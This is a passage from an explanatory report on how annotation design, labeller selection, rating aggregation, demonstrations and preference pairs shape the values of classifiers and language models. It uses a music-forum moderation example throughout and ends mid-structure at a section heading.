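The design of the form affects labellers' answers even when the definitions are identical. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) had 917 people in the United States label 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language, using five versions of a form with the same tutorial. Labellers reported hate speech in 26.8% of answers when one screen offered both categories and "neither", and in 33.5% when they judged their whole batch for hate speech before going through it again for offensive language. Reports of offensive language ranged from 51.6% on the single screen to 59.0% when labellers judged the whole batch for it first.

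Kern and colleagues then fine-tuned a BERT classifier on the labels from each version. On a test set that pooled all five versions, balanced accuracy for offensive language (the average of the accuracy on offensive and on inoffensive tweets) ranged from 0.772 for the single screen to 0.802 for the best alternative. The difference is modest, but the single screen takes the fewest clicks, and the researchers suspect it is the most common design in practice.

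Language models now do much of this labelling, and they are also sensitive to layout. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) gave the same 3,000 tweets to seven models under 12 designs, without changing the definitions. When a model repeated the task under the same design, its labels agreed closely (a median kappa of 0.91). Between designs, the median fell to 0.76. Presenting tweets in batches of six lowered the share labelled offensive by 5.9 points on average, and asking for a confidence score raised it by 2.3. Across all models and designs, the share of tweets labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0%.

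The effects on people did not predict the effects on models. Asking about both categories together lowered people's rate of offensive labels by about 6 points and raised the models' rate by 2.7. A developer who pilots a form with people therefore has to test it again before using it with a model. Reiter and colleagues did not train any models on the resulting labels, so it is unknown how much these differences would affect a fine-tuned model.

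### Stating the value in the model's input

A developer who doesn't want to build one standard into the labels can put the standard in the input. *Enabling Classifiers to Make Judgements Explicitly Aligned with Human Values* (Bang, Yu and colleagues, 2022) did this for sexism. Each training example paired a text with a written value, and the same text had different labels under different values. A remark that stereotypes women's work was labelled "sexist" under the value "Men and women are equally capable for any role", "non-sexist" under an opposing value that biology makes certain roles more appropriate for women, and "not applicable" under an unrelated value.

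The researchers wrote 38 values, two for each of 19 kinds of sexism, and used the language model OPT-175B to generate training texts. The best of their small fine-tuned classifiers reached 74% accuracy, compared with about 34% for random guessing. When they left three kinds of sexism out of training and tested on those, the best accuracy was about 58%.

Unlike the fixed codebooks in Mishra and colleagues' experiments, the written value varies between training examples and the label changes with it, so a model that ignores the value will often be wrong. The test was fairly easy, though, because people had already classed every test text as sexist and the researchers derived the labels from each text's category. A classifier could do well by checking whether the value and the text share a topic and which side the value takes, without judging any doubtful cases.

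Larger models can be given a criterion in the prompt without special training, but they don't apply it reliably. Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026), in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, tested four models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with separate criteria for harmful intent and for usable instructions. The question "how do I kill a person and get away with it?" shows harmful intent but contains no instructions, yet Llama-3.1-70B called it unsafe under both criteria. When the two criteria required different verdicts, the models got both right in 6 to 53% of cases, depending on the model and the dataset. Some of the apparent errors may be mistakes in the answer key, which was produced by applying a formula to GPT-4.1's ratings. In a sample of 200 texts, the majority of five human labellers agreed with the key on 84% of the intent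 labels and 98% of the instruction labels.

### Direct judgement or facts first

None of these experiments shows which procedure gives the right verdict when factual and normative labels conflict. Balagopalan and colleagues treat that as an open question, particularly where the facts are ambiguous. Liao and colleagues faced the same question when they trained a judge model to be more consistent. They moved its verdicts on the whole set of rules towards its verdicts on single rules, which cut inconsistency from 71% to 38%, but they note that training in the other direction would have been equally valid.

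Asking labellers about facts and deriving the verdict from their answers has practical advantages. A forum member whose comment is removed can see which feature led to the decision. If the forum stops forbidding obscenity, it can recompute every verdict from the existing labels without hiring more labellers. Smaller questions can also be easier to answer. *MLLM-as-a-Judge for Image Safety without Human Labeling* (2025) gives examples in which GPT-4o misjudged an image under a long safety rule but correctly judged a condition within it, such as whether any people or animals were visible.

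One argument for direct judgement is that institutions already use it. Juries don't usually report their factual findings before the verdict, and US Supreme Court justices vote on the outcome before one of them writes the reasons. Direct judgement also lets labellers consider a rule's purpose. In a 1958 debate between legal philosophers, H. L. A. Hart held that a rule's text is enough for most cases, and Lon Fuller that its purpose always plays a part. Suppose a forum member reports harassment and quotes the obscene message she received. A program that goes from "obscene language present" to "violation" would delete her complaint, but a moderator would almost certainly leave it up. Language models can also take purpose into account to some extent. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) found that their judgements of violations followed both the text and the purpose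 of a rule, although the wording of the prompt and the labels on the answer scale also affected those judgements.

The weakness of direct judgement is that labellers may not be equally lenient with everyone. They might excuse rough language from people who talk as they do and condemn it in others. Prejudice probably doesn't explain the gap over school lunches, but moderators' leniency could still be unfair.

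For a rule such as "no phone numbers", facts are enough, and factual and normative labels should rarely differ. Where the model has to exercise discretion in place of a moderator, the better evidence favours normative labels, at least in the test set. Labellers can provide both a verdict and the features behind it in one pass if they are asked for the verdict first, as Balagopalan and colleagues did. But these features are reasons for a verdict, and people report them less often than they would if no rule had been mentioned, so a later project shouldn't reuse them as neutral descriptions.

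## Choosing labellers and combining their judgements

Once the music forum's staff have settled the categories and the question, they have to decide whom to ask and what to do when the answers differ. Two labellers might read "that set was filthy" as praise and a third as abuse. Both decisions change the training data, though the finished file may not record either.

### How companies choose labellers

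*Whose Ground Truth?* (2021) points out that companies often select crowd workers on quality metrics and give little consideration to their background or experience. These metrics often reward agreement with an answer key, as Meta's entrance test for Llama 2 labellers did. A worker who interprets slang differently from the key can fail such a test, as can one who clicks at random.

Outsiders can seldom check who passed. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, cite an analysis that found the makers of major language models almost stopped reporting their labellers' backgrounds and training after 2022. They recommend that developers recruit labellers the way survey researchers recruit respondents. A developer would define the population the model is meant to serve, set quotas for its subgroups, and record labellers' traits so that it can correct imbalances later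 by weighting.

A varied group of labellers makes little difference if the employer dictates how they must interpret the material. For *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020), Miceli and colleagues spent several weeks at two companies that label images. They found that the interests and priorities of people higher up shaped the workers' interpretations, and that everyone largely took the imposed classifications for granted. Such fieldwork can't measure how many labels would have differed under other instructions. But the effect could be large, since detailed guidelines greatly increased agreement in Röttger and colleagues' experiment.

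### Ratings from 1,095 people

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) varied who supplied the ratings and how they handled disagreements between raters, then fine-tuned models on the results. They recruited 1,095 participants, about half in the United States and half in Germany, through the online research platform Prolific. Each person rated five chatbot answers for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". That gave 27,375 ratings, or 5,475 for each quality.

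All the prompts were about gender, and many were hostile. A model without safety filtering wrote the answers, and was sometimes instructed to respond as a believer in patriarchy or as an empathetic person. The study used 1,761 prompt-answer pairs, each rated by an average of 3.1 people. For about 85% of the pairs, the raters did not all choose the same point on the scale.

Some of the variation followed demographic lines:

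| Raters | Compared with | Quality | Change in the odds of a higher rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | Women | Toxicity | −18% |
| Men | Women | Stereotypical bias | −21% |
| Conservatives | Liberals | Sensitivity | +28% |
| Conservatives | Liberals | Emotional awareness | +27% |
| Black participants | White participants | Sensitivity | +58% |
| Black participants | White participants | Emotional awareness | +44% |
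| Aged 51–60 | Aged 18–30 | Helpfulness | −41% |

Ali and colleagues write that men rated the answers "18% less toxic", but the figure comes from an odds ratio. If 40% of women agreed that an answer was toxic, the statistical model would predict that about 35% of men would agree, a difference of 5 percentage points. Similarly, the 44% figure for emotional awareness means that if 40% of White participants agreed that an answer was emotionally aware, the model would predict that about 49% of Black participants would agree. Black and White participants did not differ reliably on toxicity, and Germans and Americans did not differ reliably on anything.

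### Models tuned on one group's feedback

The researchers next fine-tuned seven open models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on the ratings of one group at a time, using DPO with low-rank adapters. Each comparison between two groups used equal numbers of ratings from both. GPT-4o-mini then scored the tuned models' answers for toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 1, and for emotional awareness, as either 0 or 1.

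Models tuned on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models tuned on men's. Models tuned on feedback from liberals scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness than those tuned on feedback from conservatives, and models tuned on feedback from White raters scored 0.046 higher than those tuned on feedback from Black raters. All three differences were statistically significant but small. By comparison, tuning on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242.

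Conservative and Black participants had rated the answers as more emotionally aware, yet models trained on their feedback scored lower on emotional awareness. This may be partly because DPO learns from comparisons between answers, which stay the same if a group adds a point to every rating. The models must have learned from something else, such as differences in how the groups ranked the answers.

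The standard GPT-4o-mini applied as judge could also have contributed. Two human experts checked 50 answers and agreed with its scores 85% of the time, but the check doesn't establish whose idea of emotional awareness the scores reflect. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) compared the ratings of 23 open models with those of human groups on offensiveness, politeness and intimacy. With no demographic information in the prompt, most of the models rated more like White raters than like Black or Asian raters, and the models generally rated most like college-educated raters. The study did not include GPT-4o-mini, but if its ratings follow the same pattern, a model tuned on White participants' feedback would score better partly because GPT-4o-mini's judgements are closer to theirs.

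### One item under five treatments

Suppose three people rate a chatbot's answer for toxicity, where 1 means "strongly disagree" that it is toxic and 5 means "strongly agree". They give it 2, 2 and 5. Ali and colleagues tried five ways of turning such ratings into training data. The table applies each one to this invented item and gives the average change in toxicity that the researchers measured after tuning on the whole dataset:

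| Treatment | What the item contributes | Change in toxicity after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Keep all ratings | 2, 2 and 5 | −0.242 |
| Rounded mean | 3 | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | 2 | −0.158 |
| One rater only (here the first) | 2 | −0.146 |
| Full consensus | Nothing, because the item is dropped | −0.039 |

Taking the mean turns a sharp split into "neutral", a rating that nobody gave. Majority vote gives 2, which makes the item look uncontested. Using only the first rater's score also gives 2 here, but would have given 5 if the dissenter had come first.

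These differences also affect preference training. Suppose the same three people each rated another answer to the prompt 3. Majority voting scores the original answer 2 and the alternative 3, so the original wins as the less toxic one. Averaging scores both answers 3, which yields no preference pair. If the developer keeps each person's ratings, two people prefer the original answer and one prefers the alternative. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a two-to-one split fits a score gap of ln 2, or about 0.69. A lone majority pair has no finite best-fitting gap, because a reward model can always reduce its loss by widening it. Keeping the full ratings therefore preserves the disagreement in the training data.

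### Whether disagreement caused the improvement

Ali and colleagues found that keeping all ratings reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority vote did (0.242 against 0.158). They conclude that disagreement among raters carries a meaningful signal. However, the unaggregated dataset was also larger, with 5,475 ratings compared with at most 1,761 when each item had a single label. They report no comparison between datasets of equal size.

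Dataset size is an even bigger problem when full consensus is required. If raters disagreed on about 85% of items, only about 260 remained, so the poor result may reflect a shortage of examples. Other datasets would shrink sharply too. In *The Ghost Annotator*, Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026) examined four collections of online comments rated for hate speech, acceptability, offensiveness or violence. Labellers were unanimous on 36% of the items in one collection, 11% in another, and 2% or less in the remaining two.

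But size can't explain everything, because the averaged ratings also gave each item a single label and did nearly as well as the full set. Training on the averages reduced toxicity about 45% more than training on the majority vote did. This favours using the strength of every rating, including the dissenter's 5, but it weakens the case that training must preserve the disagreement itself, since averaging removes it.

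Majority vote was also a weak baseline in this study. With about three raters and five possible answers, an item often has no majority, and the researchers broke ties at random. For those items, majority vote amounted to picking one rater's answer, which probably explains why the two methods performed so similarly. A dataset with 20 labellers per item would test majority vote more fairly.

The comparison of rating scales has similar weaknesses. The five-point scale reduced toxicity by 0.242 and the binary scale by 0.198, a difference of about 22%. But the researchers made the binary version by converting the five-point ratings and leaving out the neutral ones, which made it smaller. Merging "agree" and "strongly agree" also creates ties where the original ratings showed which of two responses was worse. The result is a good reason to keep detailed ratings once people have given them, but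 it doesn't show how well a form with only two options would have worked.

Lower toxicity is a limited measure of whether minority views were preserved, because a model can become more polite to everyone without learning what the person who gave the 5 objected to. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) instead measured the confidence of models trained on a hate-speech dataset with three labellers per post. Its results suggest that majority labels make models overconfident on disputed posts, but the evidence covers only the boundary between "hateful" and "offensive" in one dataset and one family of models.

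### How much a group agrees with itself

Talk of "women's feedback" or "conservative feedback" suggests that each group has a shared view. Ali and colleagues checked this with Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that allows for any number of raters and for items that some of them did not see:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Krippendorff's alpha compares the disagreement between ratings of the same item with the disagreement expected between ratings drawn at random from the whole pool. On an ordered scale, a gap between 2 and 5 counts as a larger disagreement than one between 2 and 3. Alpha is 1 when labellers agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as much as chance would predict. If the average disagreement is 1.2 within items and 2.0 in the whole pool, alpha is 1 − 1.2/2.0 = 0.4.

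For toxicity, alpha was 0.38 among women and among men, 0.39 among liberals, 0.33 among conservatives, 0.35 among White participants and 0.44 among Black participants. Disagreement within each group was therefore 56% to 67% of the level expected by chance. For coding with a shared codebook, Krippendorff usually advises relying on data with an alpha of at least 0.80 and drawing only tentative conclusions when alpha is between about 0.67 and 0.80. People giving their own opinions needn't reach that standard, but members of each group still disagreed substantially.

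Some of the estimates are also based on little data. The study's 138 Black participants rated five items each. If items were assigned at random, only about 100 of the 1,761 would have had two or more Black raters, and an item with a single rater can't contribute to observed disagreement.

Comparing agreement within a group to agreement across groups shows whether the group has a distinct view. *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for three datasets of offensiveness and safety ratings. Pairs of labellers agreed 63% to 71% of the time, depending on the dataset, and belonging to the same demographic group changed that rate by at most 3.1 percentage points. A model tuned on one group's ratings therefore learns a slight average tendency along with a lot of individual variation.

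### Error, signal or something worth keeping

For decades, researchers who built language datasets treated disagreement between labellers as error, assuming that each sentence had one correct analysis. Methods for cleaning preference data continue this approach. *PLC-DPO* (2026), for example, modifies DPO to correct noisy and ambiguous preference labels. The approach makes sense where the task has a right answer or a written policy is meant to settle the question. Some disagreement does come from careless clicks and misread instructions, and a model gains nothing from learning those mistakes.

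Others argue that much of the variation in labels is legitimate. Plank, who co-wrote *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, proposed the term "human label variation" in 2022 to distinguish it from mistakes. Xu and colleagues report that an analysis of two public preference datasets found disagreement in more than 30% of examples and attributed fewer than a quarter of those cases to pure error. On this view, developers should keep disagreement because a model can learn from it, for example when to be less certain. Developers could test this claim by comparing models trained on equal amounts of data, with disagreement either kept or removed.

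Xu and colleagues go further, holding that variation expresses the plurality of human values and is an end in itself (*Selbstzweck*). Their case doesn't depend on performance, so finding that majority vote produces an equally good model would not refute it. They accept that keeping variation takes more resources, and that some systems must still reach one decision. They propose that such systems work like a court, which issues a single binding ruling by majority and publishes the dissenting opinions with it. A moderation system could similarly remove a comment and record that a third of the labellers would have left it up.

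*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that no method can combine diverse preferences into one reward without imposing value choices, and that models should instead learn each user's preferences. That could suit a writing assistant, where one user's preference for short answers needn't affect anyone else. It works less well for the forum, where all members see the same comments.

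Merging can also undo careful recruitment. PRISM, a dataset of preferences about chatbot answers, drew on 1,500 participants from 75 countries. But *Hidden Consensus* (2026) warns that even training designed for diversity can lose it when the method reduces several acceptable answers to one target. A developer who averages PRISM's ratings has paid for opinions from 75 countries and kept one number per answer. (How many examples each opinion should get in a training set is a separate decision, which comes later.)

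### People who disagree with themselves

PRISM also provides evidence for the sceptics. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for participants who had rated the same or nearly the same exchange more than once. Of 683 such pairs of ratings, 136 (about 20%) differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One participant saw a chatbot answer "Hello" with an ordinary greeting three times, and rated the replies 10, 50 and 100.

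The researchers examined 44 of these contradictions in which the prompt and answer were identical. They classed 25 as "non-attitudes", meaning the person probably had no opinion and gave a number because the form required one. In another 14, the person seemed to have formed an opinion on the spot from whatever came to mind. For example, someone rated a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps because it looked balanced the first time and evasive the second. These classifications are the researchers' interpretation. They also cover only cases already known to be inconsistent, so they don't show how common non-attitudes are.

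Wording had similar effects in PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings. When two prompts asked for the same thing in different words, the same person's ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety controls and 0 to an equivalent request.

Removing inconsistent raters is hard to justify as simple data cleaning, because it can also make the dataset stricter. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of raters rated content about 13 points more harmful on average, and filtering out the most inconsistent people changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues don't know whether such filtering would produce a better model. Consistency checks also can't detect people who always interpret a word in their own way. If one labeller takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean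 comforting, both can pass every repeat test and still disagree about most answers.

Asking each labeller to judge a few items twice would separate some of these cases. Someone who gives the concert comment a 5 both times interprets it consistently, though that interpretation may come from not knowing the slang, while someone who gives it a 5 and then a 1 is probably guessing or undecided.

### Predicting a judgement from a demographic trait

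If background shaped judgement strongly enough, a developer could use labellers' demographic traits to predict how other members of the same group would answer. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues tested this in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023), using 111,780 toxicity labels from 5,002 people in the United States. Their basic model had a separate output layer for each labeller. They then added layers shared by everyone of the same gender, age band, education or sexual orientation. As a control, they built the same layers for random groups of labellers.

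Adding layers for the real groups did not significantly improve on the basic model or on random groups. For women, for example, the average score was 62.23 without group layers, 62.25 with them and 62.41 with random groups. The "ecological fallacy" of the title is inferring an individual's behaviour from a group's average. White labellers may be more likely on average to call African American English toxic, but we can't conclude from this that a particular White labeller will.

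The test was demanding because the basic model already had each person's other labels, which may reflect whatever their demographics would have added. *Beyond Demographics* (2025), a later study of larger language models, similarly found that fine-tuning with gender, age, race and education did not significantly improve predictions of a person's ratings. Fine-tuning with that person's earlier ratings improved the predictions by a relatively large margin.

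However, two studies from 2026 report that traits can help under some conditions. In *When Does Demographic Information Help?*, Cai and Zafarani (2026) found that demographic traits were more useful for hate-speech detection when the training data were plentiful and contained little disagreement, the test items were contested, and the training and test sets included similar groups of people. Their model relies on the text and uses demographics mainly when its prediction from the text is uncertain.

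Wang and colleagues argue that researchers had been looking for the effect at the wrong level. They divide a judgement into three parts:

individual judgement = general view of the item + shift linked to the person's traits + individual remainder

No single trait explained more than 6.2% of the variation in how people labelled the same item. The remaining variation dominates any one person's answer, but averaging across people reduces it. If its variance is 0.20 for one person, its variance in the average of 80 independent people is 0.20/80, or 0.0025, while the shift that members of a group share stays the same size.

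Their results broadly fit this account. Adding a labeller's traits to the prompts of nine language models barely changed balanced accuracy on individual judgements, which went from 58.7% to 58.9%. But the mean squared error in estimating the share of all labellers who would find a text offensive fell from 0.191 to 0.132. Some of that gain came from a better estimate of the general view, which shouldn't depend on any one person's traits. Without demographic information, the models overestimated how much labellers would agree, and mentioning a particular kind of reader may have led them to predict more disagreement.

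A model's predictions can improve for a population as a whole and still be wrong about groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, give an example with two groups of equal size. In one group 80% of people choose option A, and in the other 20% do. A model that swaps the two groups' percentages still predicts the correct overall figure of 50%.

Occhipinti and colleagues found errors of this sort when they asked models to rate texts as a member of a named group. This instruction moved base models' ratings closer to those of every group. It moved instruction-tuned models' ratings closer to those of White raters and men, but further from those of Black and Asian raters and women, most strongly on offensiveness. Black raters scored comments 0.052 above the overall average on a scale from 0 to 1, while the instruction to answer as a Black person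 raised the models' scores by 0.080. Women's ratings were almost exactly average, but the instruction to answer as a woman raised the models' scores by 0.039.

A developer therefore can't replace missing labellers with a prompt that describes them. The music forum would do better to recruit members who use its slang, and to store each rating under an anonymous labeller number so that it can try other ways of combining the ratings later. It also needs enough labellers, because when opinion is evenly split, the share of "insult" labels from three people has a standard error of 29 percentage points, compared with 10 points for 25 people. Detecting a 5-point difference between two groups on a single comment would take roughly 800 people in each group, so the forum would have to look for such differences across many comments.

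## Choosing example answers and preference pairs

A labelled comment teaches a model to produce one short output, such as "insult". If the music forum also wants a chatbot that advises its moderators, someone has to supply whole answers. Besides a verdict, each answer has a tone, a length, reasons, and often an unrequested opinion.

Training on a demonstration teaches a model the whole answer, including any opinions in it, while training on a preference pair mainly teaches it how the preferred answer differs from the other. Suppose a moderator asks about the comment "that set was filthy", and both answers advise leaving it up, but the preferred one is friendlier. Training on this pair rewards friendliness but teaches the model almost nothing about whether the comment should stay, because both answers give the same verdict. To teach the verdict, the pair needs one answer that recommends keeping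 the comment and one that recommends removing it.

### Eighty answers for GPT-3

*Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets* (Solaiman and Dennison, 2021) showed that a small amount of text can change a model's answers. Solaiman and Dennison fine-tuned GPT-3, OpenAI's main language model at the time, on 80 questions with answers of 40 to 340 words. The dataset was about 120 kilobytes, according to OpenAI's *Improving language model behavior by training on a curated dataset* (2021). GPT-3's original training data was 570 gigabytes, nearly five million times as much.

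The researchers picked eight sensitive categories, such as health, relationships and terrorism, and wrote down the position the model should take on each. On human characteristics, for example, it should oppose unhealthy beauty standards and treat attractiveness as subjective. Of the 80 questions, 70 covered broad topics like history and government policy, and the other ten targeted categories where the model had done badly at first. A professional writer wrote the answers, because an earlier attempt using one researcher's answers had given poor results. The writer answered "What makes a person beautiful?" by explaining that standards differ between people, cultures and generations.

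For the test, each model answered 40 new questions three times, and three people rated every answer from 1 to 5 for how well it matched the chosen position. The largest model's average rating across the eight categories rose from 2.88 to 3.92. It rose most on human characteristics (2.55 to 4.35) and least on terrorism (3.26 to 3.47). Only six of the test questions resembled a training question, so the model was not just repeating answers it had seen. Solaiman and Dennison suspect it drew on similar text from pretraining.

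They also trained control models on 100 excerpts from books and Wikipedia that took no particular stance. The toxicity of these models fell between that of the original and the value-targeted models. But the excerpts weren't questions and answers, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the values from the effect of practice at answering questions. Equally well-written answers with the opposite values would have been a better control, and the researchers suggest something similar for later work.

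The two researchers chose the values themselves. They relied largely on United States and international human rights law and, as OpenAI adds, on Western movements for equality such as the US civil rights movement. They described this as the lens they "felt able to model" and did not present it as universal. The raters judged how closely answers agreed with these positions, so a high rating means that the model gave the intended answer, whether or not that answer was good.

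### How far and how fast demonstrations move a stance

PALMS compared models before and after training. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia and colleagues also tested models repeatedly during training, using Llama 3 (3 and 8 billion parameters) and Qwen 3 (4 and 8 billion). Each test used the 550 questions and the GPT-4o stance scores described earlier. To check GPT-4o's scores, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro score 25,000 answers too, and the two models chose the same label 93% of the time.

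They used two measures, which they calculated separately for each stance:

- **Drift magnitude** is the stance's share at the end of a training stage minus its share at the start.
- **Drift time** is the fraction of the stage's training steps that pass before the share comes within the 95% confidence interval of its highest or lowest point.

Suppose the neutral share rises from 0.30 to a peak of 0.70 and stays there, and the margin is 0.03 on either side of the peak. If training takes 6,000 steps and the share first reaches 0.67 at step 600, the drift magnitude is 0.40 (0.70 − 0.30) and the drift time is 0.10 (600 / 6,000).

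As described earlier, WildChat made Llama-3-3B much more neutral on immigration, while Alpaca mainly made it more supportive. The shift towards neutrality had a drift time of 0.09, meaning it took about 9% of training. The model went through WildChat's 255,751 training examples three times, so 9% of training was about 69,000 conversations, more than Alpaca's entire training set (46,801). The change may have come sooner than the researchers could measure, because they saved the model only every 500 steps, or about every twelfth of training.

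To find out where the stances came from, Bhatia and colleagues searched both datasets for examples close in subject to the test questions and scored those as well. In WildChat 72.3% were neutral, while in Alpaca 67% were supportive. The models had moved towards the stances of their data, although both datasets exist to teach models to follow instructions and not to teach political views. WildChat and Alpaca also differ in size, in the kind of prompts they contain and in who wrote the answers, so this comparison can't show that the mix of stances alone made the difference. (Experiments that control the mix come in the next section.)

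### Why common preference data change stances little

Bhatia and colleagues next trained the fine-tuned models on two popular preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, using about 61,000 pairs from each. They compared DPO with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common form of the reward-model training described earlier, and SimPO, which resembles DPO but needs no frozen copy of the starting model. SimPO trains the model to raise the average log-probability per token of the preferred answer above that of the rejected one by a fixed margin.

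The stances changed little after supervised fine-tuning. With DPO on UltraFeedback, for example, support on immigration rose by 0.02 and opposition by 0.10. The paper describes the drift as "minimal to no", which slightly understates it, because on climate change PPO raised support by 0.20 and SimPO by 0.27.

The researchers blame a small value gap, meaning that the preferred and rejected answers usually express much the same values. They measured it as the distance between the stance scores of the two answers:

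gap = √((s₁ − s₂)² + (n₁ − n₂)² + (o₁ − o₂)²)

Here s, n and o are the probabilities of support, neutral and oppose for each answer. If the preferred answer scores 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10 and the rejected one scores 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, the gap is about 0.07. If the answers take opposite sides, with scores of 0.90, 0.10 and 0 for one and 0, 0.10 and 0.90 for the other, the gap is 1.27, close to the maximum of 1.41. Most pairs in both datasets had a very small gap. Their answers differed mainly in length, tone or style, so the models could learn mainly those differences from them.

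### Pairs with a wide value gap

To test this explanation, the researchers made pairs that did disagree. They took 9,453 prompts from the two datasets and had another model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, write one answer in support of a value and one against it. One version of the data marked the supportive answers as preferred, and the other marked the opposing ones. The table gives the change in the preferred stance for Llama-3-3B after its WildChat training:

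| Method | Immigration, support preferred | Immigration, opposition preferred | Abortion, support preferred | Abortion, opposition preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.00 | +0.08 | −0.01 | +0.01 |
| DPO | +0.53 | +0.46 | +0.84 | +0.90 |
| SimPO | +0.15 | +0.02 | +0.43 | 0.00 |

The same pairs changed the model a lot under DPO and hardly at all under PPO. Bhatia and colleagues argue that DPO amplifies a stance the model already tends to take but moves it only partway towards one it rarely takes. The immigration results fit this explanation, but the abortion results don't. Opposition to abortion rose by 0.90, which means the model almost never opposed it before DPO and almost always did afterwards.

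The researchers attribute PPO's stability to its penalty for moving away from the starting model, and loosening the penalty allowed larger shifts. They suggest that SimPO stops training the model toward the preferred answer once that answer is far enough ahead of the rejected one. The size of the training steps may also have mattered, because the researchers followed the usual settings for each method, which gave DPO a learning rate 20 times as high as the other two.

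PPO did not always preserve values, either. When Llama-3-3B was trained on Alpaca first, PPO raised opposition to immigration by 0.37, compared with 0.26 for DPO. These figures may be wrong, because the paper prints identical drift magnitudes for the Alpaca-trained Llama and Qwen models, and one set is presumably a copying error.

Developers can find pairs with a wide gap in existing data instead of inventing them. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, searched six public preference datasets for pairs in which one answer clearly followed a given value better than the other. They found 4,000 pairs for each of 49 values from Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how its Claude models should behave. The datasets had too few examples for 17 other values. DPO on the pairs they found consistently moved four base models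 towards the intended value.

Training on one value also changed how far the models followed other values, and these side effects were hard to predict. The similarity between two values' written descriptions barely predicted whether training on one would affect the other (a rank correlation of 0.05). Comparing the model's internal activity as it applied each value gave the best predictions, with a correlation of 0.45. A developer who trains a model for "empathy" therefore can't tell from the word what else will change.

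How much each training stage contributes seems to vary between models. Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* reports that versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with only supervised fine-tuning behaved much like the finished models on safety tests, though the team warns against extending this to other families. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026) studies advice that puts warmth ahead of what the user needs. In OLMo-2 7B, by contrast, supervised fine-tuning left the rate of such advice at 52.3% on one group of questions, while DPO cut it to 13.8%. This may be because the preference pairs contained a contrast that the demonstrations lacked, but the study doesn't test that explanation.

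### Asserting a value or describing a scene

Two texts on the same subject can differ in how strongly they teach a value. In *Assert, don't describe*, Brazilek and Dunn (2026) tested ten features of writing about animal welfare. For each feature, they made 100 pairs of short passages meant to differ only in that feature. One pair, which tests moral vocabulary, is about an animal stuck in a ventilation shaft. The first passage refers to a "moral duty" to free trapped animals and calls neglect a form of cruelty, while the second mentions a "protocol" and the risk of contamination. The researchers then fine-tuned two base models on each set of 100 passages, five times each with different random seeds.

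The test had 50 questions, each with a pro-welfare answer and an alternative that acknowledged the animals' interests but decided against them. A model's preference score is the average log-probability per token of the pro-welfare answer minus that of the alternative. The table shows how much higher the score was after training on passages with the feature than on passages without it:

| Feature of the passages | Llama-3.2-1B | Mistral-7B |
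|---|---|---|
| Certainty | +0.192 | +0.013* |
| Moral vocabulary | +0.174 | +0.073 |
| Emotion words | +0.171 | +0.043* |
| Evaluative adjectives | +0.164 | +0.039* |
| Narrative structure | +0.162 | +0.029 |
| Severe harm | +0.103 | +0.110 |
| Present-day setting | +0.069 | +0.069 |
| First person | +0.003* | Not significant |
| Concrete sensory detail | −0.064 | −0.072 |
| Hedging | −0.142 | −0.095 |

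(An asterisk marks a difference that was not statistically significant.)

Brazilek and Dunn advise writers to assert a position instead of describing a scene neutrally. However, both base models, Llama and Mistral, already preferred the pro-welfare answer on 48 of the 50 questions before any fine-tuning, so the experiment mostly measured how well each kind of text preserved an existing leaning. Llama started with a score of 0.774, and most of its fine-tuned versions scored lower. Only the passages with moral vocabulary (0.891), evaluative adjectives (0.863) or severe harm (0.829) raised its score. Confident writing made the largest difference in the table, but it did not raise Llama above its starting score. Mistral started at 0.594, and most of its fine-tuned versions stayed there or rose slightly.

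Style could account for part of the result. Every alternative answer makes a concession before its conclusion, so a model just trained on flat assertions may favour the pro-welfare answer because it is plainer. One of the "evaluative" passages praises a rescuer's speed and competence without taking a view on animals. The moral vocabulary pair has a different problem, since it changes the reason for rescuing the animal as well as the wording.

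For the forum, the finding suggests that the answer "Leave it up, because mock abuse between friends harms nobody" would teach the rule better than a remark that members often use "filthy" as praise. This approach is worth trying, but nobody has tested it on moderation advice. Removing every "may" and "possibly" could also teach a model to sound sure when it shouldn't, and Brazilek and Dunn did not measure this effect.

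The format of the text may matter as well as its wording. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained a model on 3,000 synthetic documents expressing compassion for animals, between pretraining and the usual fine-tuning. The model scored 77% on a 26-question test of animal ethics, compared with 40% for approaches based on instruction tuning.

### Answers written by another model

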